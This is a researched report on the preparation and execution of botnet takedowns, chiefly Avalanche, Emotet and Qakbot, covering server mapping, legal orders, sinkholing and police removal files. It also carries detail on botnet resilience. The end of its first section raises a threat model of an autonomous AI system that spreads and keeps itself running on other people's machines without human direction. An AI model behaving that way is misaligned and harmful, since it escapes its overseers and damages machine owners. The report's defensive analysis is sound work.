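# Years of preparation behind brief botnet takedowns, and what they imply for defence against a new autonomous AI threat

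## Botnets, takedowns and the two phases of an operation

A botnet is a network of computers infected with malicious software, or malware, that somebody controls as a group without the owners' knowledge. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal bank passwords and flood websites with traffic, and they rent them to other criminals who want a way into a company's network. Taking down a botnet means cutting its operators off from the infected machines. Police and prosecutors usually do this with private companies, and the public sees only a short part of the work. On 30 November 2016, thirty countries moved against Avalanche, a platform for distributing malware. The one-day action followed an investigation of more than four years, according to Interpol's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016).

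Published botnet sizes deserve some suspicion, partly because people count internet addresses and report them as computers. *So You Want to Take Over a Botnet* (Dittrich, 2012) reviewed nine well-publicised takedown efforts and noted that estimates sometimes differ by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Dittrich's table lists Mariposa, a botnet whose operators Spanish police arrested, at 12 million, while *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) gives about 600,000.

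### How infected machines receive instructions

An infected computer is of little use to a criminal until it can receive instructions. In most botnets, the operators send these through a command-and-control server. The infected computer initiates contact by repeatedly trying to connect to addresses listed in the malware.

An August 2023 FBI affidavit (US Department of Justice, 2023) describes how operators controlled Qakbot, a botnet of roughly 700,000 machines. Each infected computer held a list of 10 to 20 servers and tried them in order every one to four minutes. These outer servers were victims' computers on which the operators had installed an extra module, and they only passed encrypted messages to a middle tier of rented machines. The middle tier passed the messages on to the server that controlled the botnet. From there the operators, or customers who had paid for access, could order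 any infected machine to download a new version of Qakbot or other malware.

Other botnets look up a domain name instead of a fixed numerical address, so the operators can move to a new server and point the old name at it. Some also compute new names. Nadji and colleagues recount that later variants of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 pseudo-random domain names a day, and the operators needed to register only one of them to regain contact with the infected machines. In peer-to-peer botnets, infected machines pass instructions to one another and can work without central servers.

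### What a loader sells

Many of the botnets that police have targeted are loaders, also known as droppers, whose main job is to install other malware. *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers* (Riehle, 2024) describes the dropper as the first step in a chain of infection. It arrives through an email attachment, hacked website or bundled software, installs the other malware, and then becomes inactive or deletes itself.

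Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues obtained 16 servers belonging to the Cutwail spam botnet in August 2010, so their paper, *The Underground Economy of Spam*, could follow the process from the operators' side. A loader called Pushdo ran first on the victim's machine and contacted its own control server. It then downloaded the Cutwail spam program, a list of addresses for Cutwail's servers, and a component that hid the infection. Cutwail started only after these downloads, then contacted one of the listed addresses and waited for work, which came as message templates and lists of email addresses. Only one of the servers ran both Pushdo and Cutwail, which the researchers took as a sign that the spammers were paying a separate group for each machine it infected.

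Ransomware groups buy the same access and make more money from it. Such a group steals an organisation's data, encrypts its computers and demands money, but it first needs a foothold inside the network, which a loader botnet can sell it. The Qakbot affidavit names Conti, REvil and Black Basta among the groups that used the botnet to get in, and it includes a rare example of the price. One victim arranged to pay a ransom of about $100,000 in bitcoin in 2021, and about $48,000 went to an address that a Qakbot administrator had supplied. This single case may not be typical, but nearly half the ransom is a high price for access. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reports that one suspect in a later investigation had earned at least €69 million by renting out infrastructure for ransomware.

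The trade also makes loaders attractive targets for police, since one supplier serves many gangs. Investigators linked the droppers they targeted in May 2024 to at least 15 ransomware groups, according to The Record's *Over 100 malware servers shut down in 'largest ever' operation against botnets* (2024).

### Ways to break a botnet

The most direct method is for police to seize the servers or for a hosting company to switch them off. If nothing else is done, the botnets can recover, as they did after McColo, a hosting company that sheltered several of them, lost its internet connection in 2008. Spam fell by as much as two-thirds but, Nadji and colleagues write, returned to its normal level as the botnets moved to other hosts.

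When infected machines find their servers by domain name, defenders can seize the domains. In February 2010 Microsoft persuaded a US court to order that 277 domains used by the Waledac botnet be taken offline. Nadji and colleagues examined 45 botnets active in 2013 and judged that 42 could probably be disabled through their domains alone. This method can therefore disable many botnets when someone has found all their domains.

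Seized domains can also be used for sinkholing, which Europol explained to Silicon Republic as redirecting infected machines' traffic to a server that police or a security company controls. Europol was speaking after the Avalanche action, in which the partners seized, sinkholed or blocked more than 800,000 domains. Sinkholing cuts the operators off from the infected machines and gives defenders a list of the machines that connect, which they can use to warn victims, but it does not remove the malware.

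To deal with that, defenders can send the infected machines a file through the botnet's own channels. Police did so in January 2021 against Emotet, a loader botnet whose servers they had taken over. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that infected machines fetched the file during an update already programmed into the malware. The file stopped the operators from communicating with those machines but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. Dittrich calls operations that also clean up the infected machines "eradication", and the law treats them differently. In 2011, a US court let the FBI send a "stop" command to computers infected with Coreflood, but required the owners' permission before the FBI could send "remove".

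Finally, police can arrest the operators. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) regard this as very important, because operators who remain free, or keep part of their botnet, may revive it in a form that is harder to disrupt. They cite Edwards and co-authors' statistical study of spam from internet providers, in which most takedowns had minimal effect after six weeks. The effects of takedowns that included a seizure appeared to last longest.

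### Lead time and execution phase

An operation against a botnet has a long lead time and a much shorter execution phase. The lead time runs from the first investigation of a specific threat to the start of the action against it. In the execution phase, the partners seize servers, redirect traffic and search or arrest suspects. The agreed date on which several countries act together is called the action day.

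Preparation for the Avalanche takedown ran from 2012 to the end of November 2016, but not all of that time was needed to take down the network. Eurojust's *Operation Avalanche* (2017) records that the authorities first planned the action day for 2015, then postponed it until late 2016 because they had not yet identified the people behind the network. At least one of the four years therefore went into making arrests possible.

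The figures for other botnets are even less precise. In Dittrich's table, the interval between first sighting and takedown ranges from seven months for Mariposa to ten years for Coreflood, and most of the nine botnets had been around for well over a year. But these intervals can include long periods without any investigation. Coreflood stayed out of view for years because it was discreet, and nobody was preparing action against it for most of that decade. Kelihos is more instructive. It fell about nine months after it appeared, and Dittrich points out that Microsoft already had a legal process in place from the Waledac case.

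Four jobs take up most of the lead time: gaining access and mapping the network, building and testing tools, obtaining legal authority, and synchronising the partners.

Investigators have to map a botnet early, because they cannot disable servers they do not know about. For Avalanche, German authorities and their partners analysed more than 130 terabytes of captured data to work out how the servers were connected. The map also has to include the botnet's backups. To find these, Nadji and colleagues ran malware samples in a laboratory, simulated the loss of the control servers, and watched what the malware contacted next. They also reviewed three earlier takedowns. In the takeover of the domain provider 3322.org, the seized domain names accounted for only a fraction of the traffic to addresses with known links to malware.

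Takedown tools take time to develop because they will run on strangers' computers. Before the Qakbot action, the FBI wrote two pieces of software for infected machines, tested them extensively and reviewed their source code to make sure they would not damage anything else. Building a tool to redirect a botnet's traffic also requires understanding the malware. Engineers at the security company Kaspersky wrote decryption programs and imitation bots to learn how Kelihos communicated before they could sinkhole it.

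Legal authority is also slow to obtain, because the servers sit in many countries and the law differs in each. In the Avalanche case, some participating countries' laws did not allow the seizure of "unborn" domains, names that did not yet exist when the lawyers reviewed them. An expert at Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, pointed out that the names would exist by the day of the action. Dittrich thinks legal process may decide whether a takedown succeeds. He reports that the four takedowns that combined it with technical measures (Waledac, Rustock, Coreflood and Kelihos) all worked at the first attempt, and that the purely technical ones did not. Nine famous cases are thin evidence, though, and a fifth takedown that used legal process does not fit the pattern. Dutch police used criminal procedure against the Bredolab botnet in 2010, and Dittrich's table marks that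 attempt as unsuccessful.

Synchronising the partners means getting them all to act at once without revealing the plan. For Avalanche this took a series of meetings and then a shared command post at Europol. Secrecy conflicts with the legal work, because every request for authority tells one more person about the plan. Team Cymru's *Taking Down Emotet* (2021), an account by a security company that took part, warns that serving legal papers on a hosting provider with criminal ties can alert the operators. In the Qakbot affidavit, the FBI asked to delay notifying victims by thirty days, arguing that the news would probably reach the administrators.

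### The arithmetic of missed servers

Acting everywhere at once takes careful preparation because even a small chance of missing each server can make the whole operation likely to fail. Suppose an operation has to catch 100 servers and has a 99 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the rest. The chance of catching them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the operation would fail more often than it succeeds. The table gives the chance of catching every server for other numbers.

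| Servers to catch | 95% chance for each | 99% chance for each | 99.9% chance for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | practically nil | 5% | 74% |

The bottom row is plausible. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) reports that a round of raids on several loaders in May 2025 took down about 300 servers.

If the same operation against 100 servers runs over two days, it might catch the first 50 with a probability of 99 percent each. The botnet's operators then notice and start moving their servers, and the probability for each of the remaining 50 drops to 95 percent. The chance of catching all 100 is 0.99^50 × 0.95^50, or a little under 5 percent. The 95 percent figure is invented, but a drop of that kind is hard to avoid, and the operators can respond in much less than two days. Qakbot's infected machines called in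 every few minutes, so one working path to the controlling server would have let the administrators send out a new version of the malware, with a new list of servers, within hours.

A single surviving control server may therefore be enough for reconstitution, in which the operators rebuild the botnet or an equivalent one. Pushdo and Cutwail recovered with considerably more than one server left. In 2010, Stone-Gross and colleagues identified 30 control servers and asked the hosting companies to shut them down, and more than 20 were taken offline. According to Dittrich, spam dropped for about 48 hours, until backup servers took over and the botnet returned to full strength. The researchers had wanted insight into the servers, though, and had not expected to destroy the botnet.

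The model is crude because it treats all servers as equally important. Qakbot's outer servers were hijacked home and office computers, which the operators could replace from a stock of hundreds of thousands, while the central server controlled the botnet. Missing one outer server would have mattered far less to the defenders than missing the central one, particularly if they also held the encryption keys.

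Servers also don't escape independently of one another. eWeek's *Spammers Stay Busy Despite Pushdo Botnet Hit* reports that the 30 Pushdo servers were spread over only eight hosting providers, some of which never responded, and a provider that ignores one request will probably ignore the next. This dependence can improve the odds of seizing every server. If 100 servers are split evenly among ten providers, and each provider has a 99 percent chance of cooperating, the chance of getting them all is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. But a failure then leaves ten servers running instead of one. A leak is worse, because it can spoil every seizure at once, however carefully each server is handled.

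All four jobs take time. Police had months or years to prepare against most of the botnets above, and the botnets kept doing damage throughout. How much of that preparation was necessary, and what happened to operations that went ahead without part of it? The answers matter for defence against a threat that nobody has yet had years to study: an AI system that attacks, spreads or keeps itself running on other people's machines without continuing human direction. Defenders who met such a system for the first time might have little or no lead time. If so, which access, tools, legal powers and agreements could they put in place beforehand, without knowing what the threat will look like?

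## Emotet, 2018 to 2021: from an exposed server log to a joint action day

Emotet appeared in 2014 as malware for stealing online-banking logins, and its operators later turned it into one of the largest loaders. The German investigation that led to its takedown started from a log file that had been left exposed. Linda Bertram, a prosecutor at the Frankfurt public prosecutor general's cybercrime office (ZIT), describes what followed in *Gefangen im Netz* (2022), her slides for a talk to the German computing society.

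Analysts at the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, were studying Emotet when they got a lead on a server in Brazil. Infected computers were fetching Emotet-related malware from it, and anyone could read its logs. The BKA used the logs to identify a machine in Germany that was important to Emotet's infrastructure. ZIT took over the case and put that machine under surveillance.

The machine yielded no further leads, but the BKA found leads to other servers by analysing the malware. Many intercepts of server traffic followed, and investigators did most of the mapping through this undisclosed listening, which they call covert access. BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021), which relays the BKA's own statement, reports that police first identified several servers in Germany and that data from these led them to servers in other European countries.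 They then obtained data on the foreign servers through legal assistance, the formal process by which one country asks another to gather evidence or take measures for it.

The open log was a stroke of luck, but the useful leads came from the malware, which Emotet's operators were emailing to people all over the world. The BKA could probably have started with the malware instead. The log did point to a suspicious machine in Germany, which gave a German prosecutor something to intercept.

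Dutch police were running their own investigation. According to Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, they worked with Cryptolaemus, a group of security specialists who published their findings about Emotet on a website and on Twitter. The specialists signed confidentiality agreements and gave the police technical details. In return, the police could share some of their own findings, such as what they saw in the traffic of the botnet's servers. Computable calls this cooperation crucial, but a Europol spokesperson told SearchSecurity, a trade news site, that this was "a purely law enforcement takedown". Bertram's slides suggest how both descriptions could be true, at least for Germany. ZIT appointed people from private companies as expert witnesses, so their technical help was formally part of the prosecutors' case.

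### When the investigation began

The FBI claims the earliest start to its investigation. In 2017 Emotet infected the network of a North Carolina school district, disabled it for about two weeks and caused more than $1.4 million in losses. The district called its local FBI office, and the US Department of Justice treats that call as the beginning of the American investigation. The German investigation began in August 2018, according to the BKA. Europol described a two-year investigation in eight countries, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). A press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet* (2021) describes "over two years of coordinated work", while ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* mentions only "months".

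The lead time was between three and four years from the first investigation anywhere, and about 29 months from the start of the German case. The German figure is the better guide to how long this operation took to prepare, because the FBI's head start doesn't seem to have given it much access. CyberScoop's *FBI leaned on Dutch cops’ hacking in Emotet disruption* reports that American agents could not reach the botnet's infrastructure on their own. Europol's figure of two years may be rounded, or may count from when the countries began working together.

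The 29 months are harder to divide up, because Bertram dates none of the steps between the opening of the case and the action day. In a news report reposted by Vulners, the UK's National Crime Agency said that mapping the infrastructure took nearly two years. That would be most of the lead time, though lawyers could do their part at the same time.

Emotet kept operating throughout. The BKA put the damage in Germany alone at at least €14.5 million. Defenders could do a little in the meantime. According to BornCity, a tool called EmoCrash protected systems against infection for six months, but the operators kept their botnet.

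### A court order for servers not yet found

The FBI agent Blair Newman (2021), in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, describes three layers of Emotet servers that relayed traffic much as Qakbot's did. Tier 1 consisted mostly of hacked web servers whose owners seem not to have known they were hacked. The operators rented the Tier 2 and 3 servers and kept their control panels on Tier 3. Each copy of Emotet carried a list of dozens of Tier 1 addresses and tried them in turn roughly every fifteen minutes.

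All of these were numerical internet addresses with no domain names behind them, and they kept changing, so the partners could not disable the botnet by seizing domains. They planned instead to redirect the infected machines' traffic to servers under police control. Bertram lists the legal design of that redirection among the main difficulties of the case. A court order naming every server would have been out of date before anybody could carry it out.

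ZIT's solution was what Bertram calls a "hybrid" order, which combined elements of an ordinary seizure with the use of technical means and covered systems that investigators had not yet discovered. This coverage presumably mattered most on the action day, when police could act against a newly found server without first requesting another order. ZIT also obtained further seizure orders and relied on an "annex competence", a German legal doctrine under which an express power includes the smaller powers needed to use it. The lawyers in the Avalanche case had faced a similar problem with domain names that did not exist yet.

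A German order has no force in the Netherlands, though, and two of Emotet's three main servers were there. ZIT had to ask other countries to take the measures for it, and Bertram notes that their laws and practical means limited what they could do. A country may refuse or narrow a request for something its law doesn't provide for. ZIT therefore drafted its requests with colleagues in the three countries it was asking, the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania, who could point out what their own laws allowed while the text was still easy to change.

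In the Dutch case, the request depended on a new power, which Bertram's slides call "legal hacking". The Dutch Computer Crime Act III, in force since March 2019, lets police secretly enter a suspect's computer with a judge's approval. Information Age's *Police take down infamous Emotet botnet* reports that Dutch police later said they had "used their hacking powers" against Emotet, and CyberScoop describes their infiltration of the servers as the decisive move. The German case was already seven months old when the law took effect. If the BKA had finished its map in the first half-year, its Dutch partners would not yet have had this power, so some of the 29 months may have been useful only because the law changed during them.

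Eurojust held regular conferences, with Europol present, where police and judicial officials from Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Ukraine and Lithuania exchanged information to maintain a common strategy. They also had to plan an international action day under COVID-19 restrictions, and decided on control rooms at Europol and Eurojust, with some participants on site and the rest on video. The BKA set up its own special command structure.

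### 26 January 2021

The agencies' statements give the date of the action but not the times, so the order of the first steps is partly inferred.

The police first needed control of the inner servers, and accounts differ on how they got it. The BKA says measures in Ukraine made it possible to take over the infrastructure from one of the suspected operators, while CyberScoop credits Dutch hacking. Both can be true if the Dutch were already inside the central servers and the Ukrainian search then supplied the operator's own access. At least one partner seems to have been inside early. An affidavit that the US Department of Justice summarised two days after the action included a worldwide list of infected addresses, taken from Emotet's servers and running up to 17 January.

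Dutch police then placed a file on the central servers in the Netherlands where infected machines would look for an Emotet update. The malware analysts Hasherezade and Segura (2021) relay a report that the German BKA was behind the replacement file, whereas the Dutch statement describes an update on Dutch servers. Most likely, the Germans supplied the file and the Dutch put it in place.

Hasherezade and Segura analysed the file and found it very similar to a normal Emotet component, including the scrambled code that makes Emotet hard to analyse. If the file was not yet installed, it moved itself to a new location under a random name, set itself to start with the computer and ran again from there. On the second run it contacted its control server. The important differences were its new encryption keys and a list of police servers in place of the Tier 1 addresses.

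After that, the infected machine connected only to police servers. Newman describes these servers as a dead end that recorded each machine's address and routing information so that victims could be notified, but captured no content. German statements describe them as infrastructure for preserving evidence. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes taking the network down "from the inside" as a new approach.

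The police file also made missed servers matter less. A machine that had received it no longer had the operators' addresses or shared their keys, so a Tier 1 server the police had overlooked was harmless to it. The police only had to hold the few inner servers long enough for the infected machines to connect, rather than seize every server in the world on the same day.

Simultaneous action mattered because machines that had not yet called in were still at risk. Dutch police said, in a statement quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2021), that all the countries had to move at once to dismantle the network and prevent its reconstruction. But the partners could not switch off every server, because machines without the file could only fetch it through a working one. Feodotracker, a site that lists botnet controllers, showed about 98 active Emotet controllers before 25 January and 20 shortly after the action.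 Its maintainer could not tell whether police had commandeered any of the remaining 20.

Seizures went ahead in all eight countries. German police took 17 servers, including one that the operators used to monitor their victims and another that they used to distribute the malware. WeLiveSecurity reports that the National Crime Agency counted about 700 servers taken offline. This is far more than Feodotracker's 98, perhaps because the tracker listed only controllers that were online at the time, while the infrastructure also included machines with other functions.

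Most of the remaining Tier 1 servers belonged to innocent third parties, and for these the partners relied on ordinary notices. The FBI notified more than 20 American hosting companies of about 45 compromised addresses, and its attachés notified authorities in more than 50 countries of hundreds of others.

In Ukraine, police searched the premises of one accused person and two witnesses and then questioned them, according to Bertram. Press reports mention more suspects. The Record's *Global operation takes down part of Emotet worlds most dangerous malware* reports that Ukrainian police announced two arrests, and KrebsOnSecurity's sources spoke of several suspects. The Ukrainian statement quoted by KrebsOnSecurity says that police had identified two citizens who kept the infrastructure running. Bertram's version deserves more weight because it comes from the prosecutor's office that asked for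 the searches and dates from a year and a half later. In every version, these people maintained the servers. Many observers placed the core group in Russia, out of reach of the police.

In the United States, the FBI obtained authority to deliver the file through successive warrants of up to fourteen days, issued under a rule for remote searches. By 22 February it was applying for its fourth. Newman sought this warrant "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that the FBI and the foreign police were running a joint operation. The third warrant had expired on 19 February, so the authority lapsed for about three days. The German order's terms covered newly found systems, so it looks better suited to an operation that depends on when people switch on their computers.

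### Removal, and the objections to it

The police file would also uninstall Emotet once a computer's own clock passed 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021. The researcher who first noticed the routine gave the date as 25 March, because the code counts months from zero and so represents April as 3.

Hasherezade and Segura's company, Malwarebytes, called the uninstall routine "very simple". It deleted the Windows service and the registry entry that started Emotet, tried and failed to move the file to a temporary folder, and then quit. According to Bertram, all of Emotet's processes ended and the criminals' program stayed on the computer in quarantine. The routine didn't remove other malware, so an owner who did nothing else might still have had a banking trojan or malware that could be used in a ransomware attack.

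The disabled malware stayed on people's computers for three months. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the BKA, asked why, pointed to its January statement, which says it needed to identify the affected systems to secure evidence and let their owners clean up fully. Police can trace an infected computer only while the malware on it keeps contacting their server. The BKA passed the addresses to national computer emergency teams, in Germany the federal cybersecurity agency BSI. The BSI notified internet providers, which then notified their customers. This process takes weeks, and some customers will ignore the letter.

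Critics objected to police altering victims' computers. *Emotet-Takedown*, a commentary on the German digital-rights site Netzpolitik, argues that the BKA probably exceeded its powers and that the measures need legal review, however successful they were. The order rested on seizure, a tool for securing evidence. Recording which machines contact the server fits that purpose fairly easily. Switching off a program on tens of thousands of private computers looks more like averting a danger, and police need a legal basis for that too. The annex competence can justify some of this, but it is meant for minor accompanying steps, and this step may not have been minor.

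A German government bill of 29 May 2026, published by the Bundestag, would give the BKA and the federal police "clear" powers to stop cyberattacks, including by acting on data in IT systems. The bill suggests that the critics had found a real gap, though it does not prove that the BKA broke the law in 2021, since a legislature may clarify a power that already exists. The BKA did not wait for the bill. heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation* reports that BKA president Holger Münch called disabling criminals' infrastructure a regular tool since Emotet, used several times a year.

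An expert quoted by the security company ImmuniWeb also raised two practical worries. A removal routine could damage a computer with an unusual configuration, and hostile states might copy the method and pass off attacks as cleaning campaigns. The first worry is a reason to test thoroughly and do as little as possible on the machine, and the uninstaller did fairly little. Testing does not help with the second, because a computer's owner cannot tell a friendly update from a hostile one when both arrive through a criminal's botnet.

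The American position was even less clear. Newman's affidavit explains the new keys and server list but does not mention an uninstall date, and it says no other changes would be made to the victims' software. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), a notice for water utilities, mentions contemporary doubts about whether the removal covered computers in the United States. Any American computers that received the file presumably received the uninstall date with it.

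### Counting the machines

Accounts of the takedown give two figures for its scale that differ by a factor of about thirty. Both are reasonable, because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Date or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | Addresses worldwide that appeared infected at some point | 1 April 2020 to 22 January 2021 | Newman |
| Over 45,000 | Those in the United States that the FBI took to be still infected | Early 2021 | Newman |
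| About 2,000 | Computers in the United States that had received the police file | By 19 February 2021 | Newman |
| More than 50,000 | Systems worldwide redirected to police servers | By 16 April 2021 | SearchSecurity |

The largest number counts internet addresses collected over nearly ten months. A home computer may change address many times in that period and be counted each time. The number also includes computers whose owners cleaned or scrapped them in the summer of 2020. A whole office can share one address and be counted once, but this is very unlikely to offset the overcounting. The 50,000 figure counts systems that were switched on, still infected and able to reach a server after the action began.

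The American figures support this reading. About 4 percent of the supposedly infected US machines had received the file by 19 February, close to the overall rate of 3 percent (50,000 out of 1.6 million). An infected computer that ran all day would have tried to contact its servers about 2,300 times in those 24 days. A few machines failed to reach the servers on their list or were offline all month, but if 43,000 had still been running Emotet, far more of them should have received the file.

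Going by the BKA's count, the April removal probably reached tens of thousands of computers. WaterISAC's notice gives a figure of roughly one million remaining infected systems, which doesn't fit that count, because only a machine that had fetched the police file could run its uninstaller. The smaller number is probably closer to the botnet's true size on the day than the headline figure, so it isn't a sign that the removal failed. Dittrich's warning about botnet sizes applies to police announcements as well.

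### The return

Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the action day, and Security Affairs' *Emotet botnet rapidly growing* covered its regrowth. TrickBot, another malware family, helped by installing Emotet on machines it already controlled, as ThreatDown reported in "TrickBot helps Emotet come back from the dead". TrickBot's operators had earlier been customers of Emotet and had used it to get onto victims' computers.

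The operators needed such help because the police had their servers and the operators no longer controlled the machines they had infected. Those machines had been connecting to police servers since January and had been without a working copy of Emotet since April. The operators had to build a new botnet, starting with machines that somebody else had infected.

The group behind Emotet had kept the malware and at least some of its people. In February 2022 a Ukrainian researcher leaked the internal chats of the ransomware group Conti, and an FBI agent later confirmed in court papers that the leak was authentic. Lyngaas reported in *FBI steps up search for members of cybercrime group* (CNN, September 2023) that the chats showed at least one person administering Emotet both before the takedown and in the years after it. This supports Ife and colleagues' warning about operators who remain free.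 In the week after the takedown, an FBI specialist told reporters that the bureau was not naive about attempts to rebuild.

The second Emotet was a serious nuisance for a while. After a four-month pause in 2022, it returned to sending hundreds of thousands of attack emails a day, ITPro reports. In January 2023, The Hacker News' *Emotet Malware Makes a Comeback with New Evasion Techniques* (2023) described it as delivering other loaders, including Bumblebee and IcedID. That month the FBI served a search warrant on the hosting company GoDaddy to find out who or where the operators were, but got nothing. Researchers saw another spam campaign in March 2023. By September, specialists told CNN they had seen no activity for months.

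The takedown can be credited with confidence only for the gap from January to November 2021, when Emotet was absent for between nine and ten months after about 29 months of German preparation. The BSI's undated advice page, *About Emotet Malware*, goes further and states that Emotet is no longer a major threat because of the takedown. But Emotet was sending hundreds of thousands of malicious emails a day nearly two years after the police action, so the takedown did not end the threat, at least not directly. Microsoft had also begun to block macros, the small programs inside Word documents that Emotet had long relied on, which forced its operators to find other ways in. The takedown may still have contributed to Emotet's decline by depriving the group of its machines and its standing as the supplier everyone used.

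## Qakbot, 2023: removing malware through the botnet's own controls

The Emotet takedown of January 2021 prompted the operators of Qakbot, a rival loader, to move their servers. They pulled them out of Germany, the Netherlands and the United States and kept their back end entirely in Russia, according to research by the security company Secureworks reported in Computer Weekly's *Cyber world hails downfall of Qakbot trojan*. Western police were unlikely to be able to seize a server there. In August 2023, the FBI and its partners acted against Qakbot without needing to control its central server. They took over the relays in front of it and used Qakbot's own commands to shut the malware down.

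Qakbot was the most common loader that researchers at the security company ReliaQuest observed in the first seven months of 2023, making up 30 percent of the total, according to Dissent (2023) in *Ransomware gang QakBot resurfaces after Feds’ botnet takedown*.

The FBI set out its plan in an affidavit dated 21 August 2023, which the U.S. Department of Justice later published. In the affidavit, Tier 1 is the hijacked computers that served as relays, Tier 2 is the rented machines behind them, and Tier 3 is the server that controlled the botnet. The term "supernode" referred both to a relay and to the module that turned an infected computer into one. There were 853 active supernodes in 63 countries in mid-June 2023, according to an advisory by the US government's cybersecurity agency and the FBI (CISA and FBI, 2023).

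Supernodes made the botnet hard to seize, since police would have had to visit hundreds of homes and offices. But a supernode would install a new module for anyone who had the right commands and keys.

### What the administrators' computers supplied

The FBI got the keys by accessing computers that Qakbot's administrators used. It also accessed a command-and-control server, and Krebs on Security (2023) reports that investigators got into the online panel criminals used to monitor and control the botnet.

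The FBI also used this covert access to map Qakbot's infrastructure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023) describes eight servers in the United States that the FBI found this way, none of which controlled the botnet. One ran twelve virtual machines, each with a different antivirus program, on which the administrators apparently tested whether their latest version of Qakbot would escape detection. Screenshots they sent each other showed an antivirus program catching a malicious OneNote file. Two other servers appeared to hold email stolen from companies, 333 gigabytes from one victim and 55 from another. An outside observer of the botnet's traffic would have had little reason to connect these servers with Qakbot.

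The financial records were just as useful. One administrator kept a file called "payments.txt" listing ransomware victims, the group that had attacked each one, the date and the fee in bitcoin. Records on an administrator's computer showed fees corresponding to about $58 million in ransoms paid by victims between October 2021 and April 2023. Qakbot's administrators received only part of that total.

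The U.S. Department of Justice's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023) quotes chats in which an accomplice calculated the fees. Most were 10 percent of the ransom, so the 2021 case in which Qakbot's administrators received nearly half was unusual, but it was not the only one. In September 2022 the accomplice deducted 12 percent from a payment of 143.5 bitcoin and halved the rest, which left 63.14 bitcoin for the administrator. Exactly that amount reached an address the administrator had supplied.

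Without the ledger and the chats, investigators could easily have linked payments to the wrong victims, because the ransomware groups pooled their money. When a New York law firm paid a ransom in October 2022, the administrator received a tenth of that amount the same day, but in coins from a ransom that a Wisconsin marketing company had paid five months earlier.

### Four steps from the relays inwards

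The remote-search affidavit divides the technical operation into four steps:

1. The FBI identifies the current Tier 1 machines from the information it has collected.
2. An FBI computer contacts each of them with Qakbot's own commands and keys and tells it to install a replacement supernode module. The replacement contains a new encryption key, so the administrators can no longer communicate with their relays.
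3. The FBI tells the relays to send their traffic to an FBI server instead of Tier 2.
4. When an infected computer next calls in, the FBI server tells it to download an uninstaller.

It made sense for the FBI to replace the relays' key before redirecting them. Otherwise, the administrators could have used the old key to order the relays to switch back.

Against Emotet, police had worked from the centre outwards, placing a false update on servers they controlled. Against Qakbot, the FBI started from the relays. Extra servers make a takedown harder when police must seize every one, but here the botnet's redundancy helped the FBI, because an infected computer needed only one converted relay to reach the uninstaller. If the FBI had converted only half the relays, and an infected computer had ten working addresses on its list, the chance that none of the ten led to the FBI would have been 0.5^10,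 or about one in a thousand.

If an infected computer reached an unconverted relay first, though, the administrators could have sent it a new version of Qakbot with new keys. To prevent this, either the FBI had to convert nearly all the relays very quickly or the servers behind them had to stop responding.

Secureworks' *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot* reports that the operators' back-end servers stopped responding at about the time the uninstaller appeared, and that other machines replaced some of them. Infected computers would accept orders from the replacements only if they had a certificate for signing messages, so investigators had evidently obtained that too. It is less clear why servers in Russia stopped responding, but the FBI may have switched them off through the administrators' computers.

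### The uninstaller and its limits

Secureworks analysed the police file and found how it shut Qakbot down. Qakbot's processes on an infected computer exchanged messages through a named pipe, a Windows channel for communication between programs. Qakbot generated the pipe's name with a pseudo-random algorithm, so the name differed from one computer to the next. The police file ran the same algorithm to find the name, then sent the shutdown command, one of seven commands that the pipe accepted.

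Ending the Qakbot process was enough to keep it from returning, because Qakbot set itself to start with Windows only when it detected that the user was shutting the computer down. A process that had already ended could not do this, so the malware stayed off after a restart. The Justice Department announced that Qakbot was "being deleted", but Secureworks describes a clean shutdown of the process and does not mention deleting files.

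A file that only sends a shutdown command is less likely to damage a computer than one that searches the disk and deletes things. The FBI still had good reason to test both its files, because the computers' owners would not know that anything had happened and so could not report a problem. The supernode module could also have crashed the relays. The FBI would then have lost its route to the infected computers behind them and alerted the administrators, and it probably would not have had a second chance with the same keys.

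The uninstaller did not remove other malware that Qakbot had already installed, such as ransomware or programs that steal banking passwords. A company could therefore be rid of Qakbot and still have a ransomware group in its network. The Shadowserver Foundation is a non-profit that sends network owners reports about infections. In its *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023), it shared parts of the operators' infection database, which the FBI had copied, so that defenders could look for the other malware.

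According to Krebs on Security, investigators recovered more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other credentials and gave them to two websites where people can check whether theirs were among them. A letter to French victims, published by Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr (2023), invited them to file a criminal complaint by email instead of going to a police station.

### The warrants

A US magistrate judge can normally authorise searches only within the judge's own district. Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed one judge to authorise a remote search of hacked computers in five or more districts if the computers have been damaged. The FBI argued that Qakbot had damaged the computers by impairing the integrity and availability of their data, and it named ten districts, from Southern California to Eastern Virginia, where they appeared to be.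 Without this rule, the FBI would have needed a warrant in every affected district.

The FBI asked for fourteen days to act, with permission to do so at any hour because an infected computer might make contact at any time. It also wanted the thirty-day delay in notifying owners to start only after it had finished collecting data, so that Qakbot's administrators would have less chance to destroy evidence or flee. Separate orders were to cover recording the addresses of computers that contacted the FBI server.

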